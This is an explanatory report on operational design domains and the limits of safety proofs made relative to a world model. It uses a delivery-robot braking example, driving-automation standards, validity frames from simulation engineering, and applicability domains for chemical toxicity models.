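# Operating domains and the limits of safety guarantees made relative to a model

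## What a guarantee inside a declared domain claims

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed an automated system. The term comes from automated driving, where an ODD may confine a vehicle to motorways, daylight, or a few districts of one city. Safety guarantees for AI systems have similar limits. A proof that a system is safe applies to a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and any such model matches the real world only under some conditions. The proof is very valuable under those conditions but may be worthless outside them, and the system keeps running even when they no longer hold.

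### Where the operating domain comes from

In the US Department of Transportation's Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, published in September 2016, the department's road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked manufacturers to define an operational design domain (ODD) for every automated system by road type, location, speed range, lighting and weather, and then to test whether the vehicle could operate safely inside it. Compliance was voluntary. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a working paper from the French transport ministry, traces the international definition to this American one.

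SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering association's vocabulary for driving automation, provides the international definition of an operational design domain (ODD). It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". One example covers a driverless vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another covers a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along a fixed route. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, a 2023 standard, provides a hierarchy of attributes for describing ODDs.

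"Designed to function" describes the manufacturer's intention, so a car designed for rain may still handle rain badly. The newest edition of the vocabulary, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), notes that it is not a safety standard, so the safety requirement has to come from somewhere else. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require a manufacturer to demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley reports that the draft rules also required manufacturers to describe the ODD, including the weather, the lighting and the other road users.

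The real-world conditions that a system may meet in deployment can include some outside its ODD. BSI (2023), the British standards body, calls these deployment conditions the target operational domain. If a company declares "dry roads only" and then opens a service in Manchester, where it often rains, rain is part of the target operational domain but outside the ODD.

### The three parts of a guarantee

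*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general form for safety guarantees about AI systems, including cars. It has three parts. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions and its surroundings produce outcomes. The second is a safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which checks the system against the specification inside the world model and returns a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that improves with more computing time.

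Formally, the system is a policy, π, which chooses the next action based on past observations and actions. The world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainties, such as how a particular pedestrian will behave, cannot be given reliable probabilities. The model may instead list the possible behaviours, and the verifier then checks every one. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to π and m together. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

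This calculation does not involve the real world, so it yields a model-relative guarantee, a proof or bound showing that the system meets its specification in the given world model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They require a representation of the world model's domain of applicability because the designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time", and they want people or software to be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts of the model at run time. For a self-driving car, they ask for monitors that check the ODD assumptions during the drive and switch to a backup system when one fails.

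### A robot that can always stop

Take a delivery robot that drives on the road at up to 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. Its sensors pick out obstacles 25 m ahead, and it starts to brake 0.5 s after an obstacle comes into range. The specification is that it never hits a stationary obstacle. The world model is school physics, in which the distance the robot needs to stop is

d = v·t + v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time, g the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ the coefficient of friction, a measure of the grip between tyre and road. The first term is the distance the robot covers before its brakes act. The second is the distance it covers while braking as hard as friction allows. Friction on a level road can slow a vehicle at a rate of at most μg, and anything slowing at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. Mass cancels out, so in this model a full load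 of parcels does not change the stopping distance.

Suppose the company declares an ODD of paved roads in one district, in daylight, with friction of at least 0.5. At top speed and the lowest friction allowed, the robot needs 6.0 m to react and 14.7 m to brake, 20.7 m in all, which leaves 4.3 m to spare. A lower speed or higher friction shortens the distance, so within this ODD the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.

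On a road with friction of 0.8, the robot would actually stop in 15.2 m, so the figure of 20.7 m is more than five metres too high. This error is harmless because it overstates the stopping distance. A guarantee can still hold when its model is wrong, provided that the model errs towards caution, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that overestimate the range of possible effects where they cannot be exact.

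Frost lowers friction to 0.3, which increases the braking distance to 24.5 m and the total stopping distance to 30.5 m. If an obstacle comes into view at 25 m, the robot hits it at about 5.7 m/s (20 km/h) with its brakes fully on.

Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for much richer models. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot's discrete control decisions together with its continuous motion in the plane, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that the robot never collides with a stationary obstacle. They also covered sensor errors and imperfect actuators. The same braking term appears there as v²/2b, where b is the robot's braking power.

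They also showed that a stronger specification requires more assumptions to hold on the street. If obstacles can move, no robot can rule out every collision, because something may drive into it while it stands still. One can still prove that the robot is never moving when a collision happens, but only by assuming an upper limit on how fast obstacles travel. Proving that the robot also always leaves others enough room to stop requires two further assumptions, a minimum for their braking power and a maximum for their reaction time.

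### The form of the claim

Write D for the declared domain, m for the world model and φ for the specification. The guarantee then has this form:

If conditions lie in D, and m is accurate there, then φ holds.

The verifier establishes only that φ holds in m. The claim that m matches the street is empirical, and somebody has to measure grip, slopes and reaction times to support it. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification can show that a model contains no bugs, but it "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

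Frost therefore does not refute the proof. Mitsch and colleagues used symbols in place of numbers, so their theorems hold for any values of speed or braking power and remain true in any weather. On the frosty road the premise is false, so nothing follows about whether the robot will collide. Friction of 0.45 is also outside the declared domain, yet the robot still stops in time; it only begins to hit things below about 0.39. If a robot with a correct proof does hit a stationary obstacle, one of the premises was false, and investigators can look for which one.

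When Dalrymple and colleagues discuss world models built from the laws of physics, they suggest a more demanding approach, in which the specification itself requires that the system never leave the domain where those laws are known to be accurate. If the delivery robot's company treats adequate friction as a premise, it promises only that the robot will behave well on roads that have it. Putting friction in the specification commits the company to keeping the robot off slippery roads altogether, and proving that requires a world model that covers weather, gritting lorries and the robot's choice of route. Most guarantees in the literature on vehicles make the domain a premise, which is easier.

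### The validity envelope

"Accurate there" and "conditions lie in D" still leave something out, because a proof also rests on assumptions about the machine itself. The conditions in which a model-relative guarantee carries over to the real world form the overlap of three sets:

validity envelope = ODD ∩ domain of validity of the world model ∩ conditions in which the proof's other assumptions are true

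The domain of validity is the set of conditions in which the model is accurate enough to answer the question. Any one of the three can fail while the other two hold, and for the delivery robot at top speed, each failure alone is enough to use up the 25 m.

| Situation | Reaction | Braking | Total | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level road, friction 0.5, reaction 0.5 s | 6.0 m | 14.7 m | 20.7 m | nothing |
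| Same, but friction 0.3 | 6.0 m | 24.5 m | 30.5 m | the ODD |
| Same, but 12% downhill | 6.0 m | 19.5 m | 25.5 m | the model's domain of validity |
| Same, but reaction 1.0 s | 12.0 m | 14.7 m | 26.7 m | another assumption of the proof |

In the frosty case, the model is accurate and correctly predicts the crash when given the true friction, but the robot is operating outside the domain its makers declared.

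The hill is harder to deal with because the declaration doesn't exclude it. The district has a steep street that is paved, the weather is sunny, and the tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.5. But the formula assumes level ground. On a downhill slope of angle θ, the robot presses less heavily on the road and gravity pulls it forward, so the available deceleration drops from μg to g(μ cos θ − sin θ). Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, worked through a series of such effects, including slopes, banked curves, and turns in which steering uses grip that the brakes need.

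In the last row, the road and the physics match the proof's assumptions, but an overloaded processor takes a second to respond, twice as long as the proof allowed. Koopman and colleagues also list related cases in which the brakes are wet, worn or overheated, or the tyres are cold or have little tread left.

They also found an unnoticed assumption in a published derivation for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated vehicles with a provable minimum distance to the car in front. The original formula compared where the two cars stop after braking hard, which works only if the gap between them is smallest at the end. If the rear car has much better brakes, the two can collide before stopping even though the formula places the rear car safely behind the front one. They supply a longer equation that covers this case.

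Leaving the envelope does not always cause harm. If the robot stays out past sunset and its laser sensors work as well in the dark as by day, it still stops in 20.7 m. It has then left the ODD but not the other two sets, and the specification still holds. But the company checked its sensors and reaction times by day, so after dark the other two conditions hold by luck, and nobody can know that the specification is still met.

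Here, "exit" means any moment when actual conditions lie outside the validity envelope, whether or not anyone notices. SAE International uses "ODD exit" more loosely. Its definition allows for conditions that change quickly, such as lane markings that fade for a short stretch, and lets the driving system determine when a change is serious enough to require a fallback. This is sensible for a car that can follow its map for a few seconds. But a proof does not cover even a brief exit, so a few metres of ice matter if the robot is braking on them.

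### Putting odds on the premise

One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty and that the guarantee can be weakened to match that uncertainty. In their simplest example, a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. One should then believe that the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

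The discount grows quickly. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 100,000 steps in under three hours. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for those three hours falls to about 90 percent. The other 10 percent is the chance that the proof has stopped applying at some point. This is much larger than the chance of a crash, but the proof doesn't establish how much larger. Frost also makes the model wrong for a whole morning at a time, so a value of ε averaged over the year is far too low for that morning and too high for most of June.

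Their other main reply is that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is probably the best argument for declaring a domain. But declaring one helps only with the beliefs someone thought to write down.

Koopman and colleagues instead divide the ODD into small, strictly bounded pieces, which they call micro-ODDs, and prove safety separately in each where they can. They don't run probabilities through the braking equations, because the result would no longer be a proof. They also reject a single worst case for all weathers, because few people would want to use a car that always kept the distance it needs on an icy hill. The delivery robot might have one micro-ODD for dry roads at 12 m/s and another for frost, with a limit of 10.7 m/s that brings its stopping distance at a friction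 of 0.3 down to 24.8 m. Both proofs are then sound, and the remaining uncertainty about the road is whether the robot has picked the right micro-ODD for the current conditions.

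## How an operating domain is written down

The delivery robot's declared domain of paved roads, daylight and adequate friction is easy to understand, but a program cannot check it until someone decides when daylight ends and whether the domain includes rain. Engineers therefore start from a standard list of attributes, such as rainfall and road type, and state which values of each they designed the system for.

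### A tree of attributes

Two standards provide such a list. BSI published the British one, PAS 1883, in 2020, and the international standard ISO 34503 built on its taxonomy in 2023.

ISO's 2022 draft of the international standard divides an operating domain into three main branches. Scenery covers things that stay in one place, such as zones, lanes, road surfaces and junctions. Environmental conditions cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the things that move, namely other road users and the vehicle itself. A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens and closes, because its location never changes.

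The branches split into finer ones, and naming an attribute includes everything below it. A company that writes "rain" has declared that its robot can handle a cloudburst. If the robot can handle only light rain, which the draft defines as under 2.5 mm an hour, the company must go down a level and write "light rain". It may also add its own attributes, such as tram rails, if it puts them in the right part of the tree, justifies them and gives an objective way to measure them.

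### From a list to a test

ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, drafted a language called OpenODD for writing such a list in a form a computer can evaluate. In the concept paper for the language, an ODD is a function that takes a value for every attribute and returns true or false, much as a database query selects rows that meet a condition. Because the result can't be partial, an author who wants to exclude heavy rain has to define it, for example as more than 5 mm an hour with drops over 1 mm across.

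Programs can then compare two ODDs. In one of ASAM's examples, a city declares that automated vehicles must be able to handle traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, sometimes dense, with cyclists but no lorries, and in rain, fog and snow. A manufacturer has a vehicle that drives at up to 50 km/h in light or medium traffic, in sun or rain, and cannot handle cyclists. The comparison finds gaps in traffic density, cyclists and weather, so the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself there. Its lower speed is not a gap, provided it can cope with other vehicles travelling at 60 km/h. A program would wrongly report one if it compared the two speed ranges without distinguishing the speed of the surrounding traffic from the vehicle's own.

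Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote the ISO taxonomy as a set of templates in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuration files. A user fills in a template, and the software checks each entry against a permitted type and range. When they set a ceiling of 30 on speed limits and then entered 31, the software reported an error and named the broken rule. Some fields have defaults, such as 2.7 m for lane width, but the user has to fill in others, such as the side of the road people drive on.

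These checks catch slips in the document but don't show that it describes the vehicle correctly. For example, the ceiling of 30 in the template has no unit. Under ASAM's rule that a number without a unit is in SI units, it would mean 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The software would accept a limit of 29 whichever unit the author meant. Skoglund and colleagues leave automatic comparison of ODDs to future work, along with much of the logic for checking conditions during a drive.

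### Attributes that the author does not mention

The robot's declaration doesn't mention snow, so whether snow is inside the ODD depends on a rule that the author has to state separately. If the specification is permissive, the ODD includes every condition in the taxonomy that the author doesn't exclude, so snow is inside, whereas a restrictive specification includes only the conditions the author lists, which leaves snow out.

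| Condition | Permissive ODD | Restrictive ODD |
|---|---|---|
| The author includes it | inside | inside |
| The author excludes it | outside | outside |
| The taxonomy lists it, but the author does not mention it | inside | outside |
| The taxonomy does not list it | unclear | outside |

The last row follows guidance from 2020 that ASAM quotes. SAE International's definition requires that a system be specifically designed for the conditions in its ODD, and engineers are unlikely to have done that for something they did not foresee. ASAM recommends the restrictive rule in general but allows the permissive one for very wide domains. It also advises giving numerical ranges under either rule. A permissive ODD with no entry for lane width implies that the vehicle can use a lane 1.5 m wide.

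The restrictive rule suits a safety guarantee better in that an author who forgets something ends up with a smaller ODD. But its advantage in the last row is mostly theoretical, because the rule can't exclude a condition that the taxonomy omits, and any taxonomy is likely to omit some. Suppose that mirrored shopfronts confuse the robot's laser sensors and that the taxonomy has no entry for them. No variable records their presence, so the function returns true on a street full of mirrors as long as everything else is in range.

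### When attributes interact

Suppose the company now wants to allow light rain. Friction stays at 0.5 or above, but rain cuts the range of the robot's sensors from 25 m to 15 m. From 12 m/s the robot still needs 20.7 m to stop, so it would hit an obstacle at about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). From 9 m/s it needs only 12.8 m. The robot can therefore drive safely at 12 m/s without rain or at 9 m/s in light rain, but not at 12 m/s in light rain.

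Separate ranges cannot express this. On a graph of speed against rain, "0 to 12 m/s" and "0 to 2.5 mm/h" mark out a rectangle, and the dangerous combinations lie in one corner of it. As with the micro-ODDs for dry and frosty roads, the company can avoid a single worst-case limit, here by linking the two attributes in one condition, with v for speed in m/s and r for rain in mm/h:

(r = 0 and v ≤ 12) or (0 < r ≤ 2.5 and v ≤ 9)

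ISO's draft requires authors to define such relationships, and gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. Merging two ODDs raises the same problem. In ASAM's example, one ODD allows up to 130 km/h on highways in sunshine, and the other allows up to 50 km/h on urban roads in sun or rain. The merged ODD must allow rain only on urban roads, or it would permit 130 km/h on a wet highway.

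Linked conditions soon become numerous. Thirty attributes form 435 pairs, and some dangers arise only when three attributes combine. A formula can sometimes replace a long list of linked conditions. The company could require the stopping distance to be shorter than the sensor range, and ASAM wants its language to support such functions. Any mistake in the formula then becomes a mistake in the ODD. If the company used the formula for level ground, the ODD would include the 12% hill, where the robot cannot stop in time.

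A short restrictive ODD for the robot might look like this:

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Location | streets on the company's map of the district |
| Scenery | Surface | paved, with friction of at least 0.5 |
| Scenery | Downhill slope | at most 4% |
| Environment | Time of day | sunrise to sunset |
| Environment | Rain | none, or up to 2.5 mm/h |
| Dynamic | Other road users | pedestrians, bicycles, cars, vans, lorries |
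| Dynamic | Robot's speed | up to 12 m/s without rain, up to 9 m/s in rain |

The slope limit excludes the steep street. On a 4% slope with friction of 0.5, the robot stops in 22.0 m from its dry-weather top speed and in 13.5 m from its top speed in rain, both within sensor range. Snow, fog and horses are not in the table, so they are outside the ODD. The table also omits the robot's reaction time, but that is because it is one of the proof's assumptions about the machine.

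Speed is the only entry that the robot controls, so when rain starts, the robot can get back inside the ODD by slowing down, which takes a second or two. ISO's draft lets manufacturers include a duration in a boundary, for instance by allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain. A vehicle then doesn't have to pull over at every shower, but a proof for the whole ODD has to cover those two minutes.

### Whether the standards describe an ODD at all

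In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) argues that the standards misname their taxonomies. An ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever the engineers change a sensor. The taxonomies list features of roads, weather and traffic that any vehicle might meet, so they describe the operational domain, the surroundings in which vehicles travel. An ODD is a subset of that domain, and its specification is a finite set of statements that define it, such as "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60 km/h".

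This disagreement is partly about terminology. ISO's draft has its own definition of the operational domain, and ASAM already treats the taxonomy as separate from the ODD that refers to it. Shakeri's definition also doesn't quite fit the example, since it covers only physical surroundings and the example includes a limit on the vehicle's own speed.

Unlike a plain table, Shakeri's formal notation shows that each attribute's value depends on time and place, so the same statement can be true where the vehicle is and false further along the road. One of the paper's drawings, for example, shows a vehicle approaching a pedestrian zone. Similarly, the delivery robot needs friction of at least 0.5 over the next 22 m, where it would have to brake, but a measurement under its wheels only gives the friction where it is now.

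### Deriving an ODD from records

Experts usually write the ODD early in a project, before anyone knows how all the conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose working it out afterwards from recorded operating conditions. Each record is a point with one coordinate per parameter, such as altitude or speed. Around the i-th point they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They then combine the functions for all N points:

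α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

A condition x is inside the derived ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The threshold is chosen using held-back valid records, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a set share of future valid records, such as 10%. If some records are labelled "outside", an algorithm narrows the most influential bells until α is close to zero at each of those records.

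They tested the method on two experimental versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. They already knew the true ODD of each, and had 622,110 recorded points for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the 10% setting it identified only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

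The usual simple alternative is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records. To compare it with the new method, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data and tested points inside the gap. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of these points, and the new method wrongly accepted 4.2%. The new method's figure fell to 0.55% after they labelled the region's records as outside the domain.

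The method did much worse with sparse records. In an artificial test with five parameters, at the standard bell width and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the derived region and the true one overlapped in under 3% of their combined area. A road ODD can have dozens of attributes, and a fleet would struggle to record more than a small fraction of their combinations.

A larger problem is that the records show where a system has operated, which may not be where it is safe. If the delivery robot drove over frost all winter but never happened to meet an obstacle, the ODD derived from its log would include frost. If it never went out in the rain, the ODD would exclude rain, even if the robot might have coped well. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer the derived ODD as one piece of evidence to consider alongside expert judgement, which seems about right.

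### Who must declare an ODD

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to establish the conditions and boundaries of the ODD. The vehicle must recognise conditions that include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, the category of road and, where it applies, the geographical area. In the 2022 text, this open-ended list doesn't mention friction or slope, both of which the delivery robot's guarantee depends on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March.

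The global rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 are not yet in force. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives their starting date as January 2027. The rules consist of two instruments under separate treaties, one of which is UN Regulation 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object to the regulation, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

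The other instrument is a global technical regulation, and the duty to describe the ODD, which Sidley reported, comes from its draft. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA explained in its January 2026 request for public comments that each country that has signed the treaty is expected to start a process to adopt some or all of the text into its own rules, and that a country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

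Manufacturers will also have to choose their own vocabulary for now. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the UN working group lists a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the topics that the original versions of both instruments do not address. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply while describing their ODDs in terms that no program can compare. A city that wanted to check both vehicles against its own streets would first have to translate the descriptions into a common set of attributes.

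## Where a scientific or simulation model may be trusted

The ODD permits streets with a 2% downhill slope, where the delivery robot needs 21.3 m to stop from its top speed at a friction of 0.5. The formula for level ground gives 20.7 m. Despite this 0.6 m error, the formula is good enough to show that the robot stops within 25 m, but not that it stops within 10 cm of a painted line. A model is valid for a particular question, within a range of conditions and to a tolerance. Simulation engineers have spent fifty years working out how to write down all three.

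### Experimental frames

The systems engineer Bernard Zeigler laid out the basic theory in his 1976 book *Theory of Modeling and Simulation*. *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts*, in a later edition by Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim (2000), starts from an "observation frame", which specifies what inputs to apply to a system, what variables to measure and how to observe them over time, without describing how the system works.

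An experimental frame specifies the conditions under which people observe a system or experiment with it, and these depend on their purpose. Zeigler and Sarjoughian (2002), in *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V*, give the example of a forest fire model. A crew fighting a fire enters the known fuel, wind and terrain, and wants a detailed map of where the fire will be in five hours. Planners who want to prevent fires need to cover a wider area in less detail, with a range of possible lightning, wind and rain. The output for each run can be just whether the fire reached the houses, and the planners can rank firebreaks by how often it didn't. A model that is valid for this planning may still be useless to the crew.

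A frame can also serve as test equipment. *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023) lists its three components: a generator that produces the inputs, a transducer that analyses the outputs, and an acceptor that checks whether a run met the experimental conditions. For the delivery robot, the generator would set the speed and wet the test track, and the transducer would calculate the stopping distance. The acceptor would reject any run in which the track sloped or the robot took more than 0.5 s to react. The engineers would then put the formula through the same experiment and compare the results.

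Zeigler and Sarjoughian distinguish three levels of agreement between a model and a system. A model has replicative validity if the two agree, within tolerance, in every experiment that the frame allows. It has predictive validity if it can also forecast unseen behaviour, and structural validity if it also goes through the same internal steps as the real system. A safety proof needs at least predictive validity, since it covers drives that haven't happened yet. Adding detail does not guarantee any of these, because the components of a very detailed model can still work differently from the real ones. Narrowing the frame helps, because a valid model is easier to find for a few conditions than for many.

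Models of some systems can be tested much better than models of others. Oren (1981), in *Concepts and Criteria to Assess Acceptability of Simulation Studies*, quotes a classification by Elzas, another simulation researcher. Engineers can repeat an industrial process at will, whereas they have to wait for similar weather to recur. The climate has only one history, so on Elzas's view nobody can validate a model of it, and people can trust the modelling techniques only to the extent that they worked elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues include the world economy among the systems that may be too complex to model by hand, and a model of it would have the same problem as a climate model.

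### Validity frames

Hans Vangheluwe, Joachim Denil and colleagues at the University of Antwerp developed the experimental frame into the validity frame, a record that engineers can store with a model. It sets out the contexts in which the model can be used in place of the real system. *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, by Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, describes the frame's contents: the properties that the model should get right, the experiments that compare it with reality, the procedure for judging the results, and the ranges in which the model passed. The frame also lists "influencing factors", which are features of the surroundings that the model doesn't control but that can make it wrong.

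One example is a resistor, a component that limits electric current. A simple model based on Ohm's law calculates the current as the voltage divided by a fixed resistance. But current heats a resistor, which changes its resistance. In a simulation at constant voltage, the simple model gave a current of just under 0.39 A, while a model that included the heating settled at just under 0.365 A. Compared with measurements on a real resistor at a surrounding temperature of 50 °C, the simple model was accurate to within 0.001 A from 0 to 48.1 V. The upper limit of this range changes with the surrounding temperature.

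It also depends heavily on the tolerance. Elsewhere in the paper, Van Mierlo and colleagues give a tolerance of 0.1 A, under which even the gap of about 0.025 A between the two simulations would count as agreement.

They then had a program design a high-pass filter, a circuit that lets through signals above a certain frequency, here about 460 Hz. It had to work at up to 100 V and 1 MHz, at ambient temperatures of 20 to 50 °C. The program combined simple component models, and in simulation the circuit met the requirement almost perfectly. The physical circuit did not, because the current through the resistor and the required frequencies were both outside the resistor model's validity range. A verifier working from the same models would have approved this circuit. When the program had to keep every component model within its validity range, it produced a different circuit with more detailed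 resistor models, and the measurements came close to the simulation.

Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames*, make the judgement of validity more explicit. For an experimental frame f, a model passes if

Δ(system, model) ≤ ε

where Δ is a chosen measure of the distance between the two results in f, and ε is the threshold. They measured a resistor at five temperatures with a threshold of 0.1 Ω. A model with constant resistance passed at four of them and failed at 180 °C, and a model with temperature-dependent resistance passed at all five. They inferred that the constant model is valid from 31 to 144 °C and the other from 31 to 180 °C.

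The tested conditions, including the failures, are kept separate from the inferred range, and both are kept separate from the true set of conditions in which the model is valid, which may be infinite. This is useful because the inferred range is partly a guess. The constant model might work at 170 °C, and nobody has checked it at every temperature between those tested.

A system can also use validity frames to switch models while it runs. Biglari and Denil (2023), in *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames*, describe a car that predicts where other cars on a motorway will be before it changes lanes. The standard model is

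x(t) = x₀ + v·t + ½·a·t²

for a car that starts at x₀ with speed v and acceleration a. A cheaper model leaves out the last term. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², this makes it wrong by 1 m after one second and by 9 m after three.

Both models assume that the other cars stay in their lanes. If a car ahead is indicating, a decision tree that the designers built in advance selects a slower model that also simulates the other cars' lane changes. In the simulations, the automated car changed lanes when the car ahead wasn't indicating and stayed in its lane when it was. But drivers sometimes change lanes without indicating, and the automated car would then be using a model that assumes they stay in their lanes.

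### Validation in practice

In 1979 a committee of simulation engineers defined validating a computer model as substantiating that, within its domain of applicability, the model is accurate enough for its intended application. That domain is the set of conditions in which people have tested the model, compared it with reality as far as possible and judged it suitable. Under this definition, calling a model "valid" without naming a domain and a purpose means very little. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) applies the same idea to simulators for automated driving, and describes a model as at best "sufficiently valid" for a particular application.

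The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard for computer models of medical devices, V&V 40, bases the amount of evidence a model needs on the decision the model will inform. Engineers first state the question and the model's context of use, meaning its exact role in answering that question. They then rate the risk of relying on the model, based on how much it influences the decision compared with other evidence and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk calls for stronger evidence. The delivery company needs only a rough check of its braking formula if it uses the formula only to choose which streets to test first, but it needs much more evidence if the formula replaces the street tests.

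V&V 40 also calls for assessing how relevant the validation tests are to the context of use. A braking model may agree closely with a hundred tests on a dry airfield, yet those tests may be weak evidence of its accuracy on wet cobblestones.

Testing every chemical for toxicity would be slow and would use many animals, so regulators sometimes accept predictions from a model that relates a chemical's structure to its effects. The OECD's 2004 principles for such models call for a defined domain of applicability, which is the range of new chemicals the model can reasonably assess. They also call for a defined effect to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, measures of accuracy and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

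### A test for a new chemical

One common way to draw the boundary uses leverage, which measures how far a new chemical lies from the ones that the modellers used to fit the model. For a linear model with p coefficients and n chemicals, the leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table with one row for each of the n chemicals. Its p columns are the measured features and a column of ones for the constant term. The vector x holds the same entries for the new chemical. If the true relationship is linear and the measurements scatter around it with variance σ², the variance of the fitted value at x is σ² times the leverage h, so a higher leverage means a less certain prediction. The average leverage of the original chemicals is p/n. A common rule places a new chemical outside the domain if its leverage exceeds three times that average, or 3p/n.

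With a single feature, the formula becomes

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the original values. Suppose the modellers fitted a line to ten chemicals whose fat solubility, on a logarithmic scale, ran from 1.0 to 5.5 in steps of 0.5. The average is 3.25 and the sum in the denominator is 20.625. The line has two coefficients, a slope and a constant, so the threshold is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6.

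| Fat solubility of the new chemical | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 0.10 | inside |
| 5.5 | 0.35 | inside |
| 6.0 | 0.47 | inside |
| 7.0 | 0.78 | outside |

The test accepts 6.0, or any value up to about 6.46, even though none of the ten chemicals went above 5.5. The factor of three is a convention, and here it allows some extrapolation.

Leverage is more useful when there are several features. Suppose the model also includes molecular weight, which has a correlation ρ of 0.9 with fat solubility among the ten chemicals. If z₁ and z₂ are the new chemical's distances from the two averages, in standard deviations, then

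h = (1/n) · [1 + (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

The threshold is now 0.9, because there are three coefficients. A chemical that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both features has a leverage of 0.34. One that is 1.5 above on fat solubility and 1.5 below on weight has a leverage of 4.6, which puts it far outside the domain. Separate limits on each feature could easily accept both chemicals, for the same reason that separate limits on speed and rain did not work for the robot.

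However, leverage depends only on the features in the table. A new chemical with average weight and average fat solubility has the lowest possible leverage, even if it contains a reactive group that none of the ten had and poisons cells in a different way.

### Between the tested points

People rarely use a model in exactly the region where they validated it. The delivery company might test braking in summer, between 10 and 30 °C, and then run the robot all year. However many summer tests it runs, it needs a separate reason to think the results apply in January, such as a physical law that holds at both summer and winter temperatures.

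The model may fail under conditions that lie between two tested ones. Ice is more slippery near its melting point than when it is very cold, so braking tests on ice at −20 °C and on a wet road at 10 °C would miss the worst conditions between them. Interpolation is safe only if the model's error can't change too quickly. If the error is at most e at a tested point and grows by at most L per unit of distance, then at a distance r it is at most e + L·r. Relying on this bound requires a justification for the value of L.

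With many variables, "between" is hard to define. A natural definition is the convex hull, which Christensen and colleagues used for comparison when they derived ODDs from records. Suppose engineers test each condition at its lowest and highest permitted values while keeping all the others in the middle. With d conditions, the hull of these tests fills only 1/d! of the permitted region (d! is 1 × 2 × … × d). That is half of the region for two conditions, a sixth for three, and less than one part in three million for ten. Almost every permitted combination is then an extrapolation, even though each individual value lies between two tested ones.

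To enclose the whole region, the engineers would have to test every corner, which takes 1,024 tests for ten conditions and over a billion for thirty. In practice they rely on what they know about the problem's structure. The braking formula, for example, needs relatively few tests because physics determines how speed and friction combine.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas trust in a world model learned from data depends on the data and on how well the model generalises. The paper also notes that a learned model may keep enough information for one purpose but not for another. A model that predicts rewards can represent two situations identically even though they differ in a fact that the system needs to act safely. For example, a model that predicts the delivery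 robot's arrival times might not represent a child behind a parked van, because such children hardly ever affect the arrival time.

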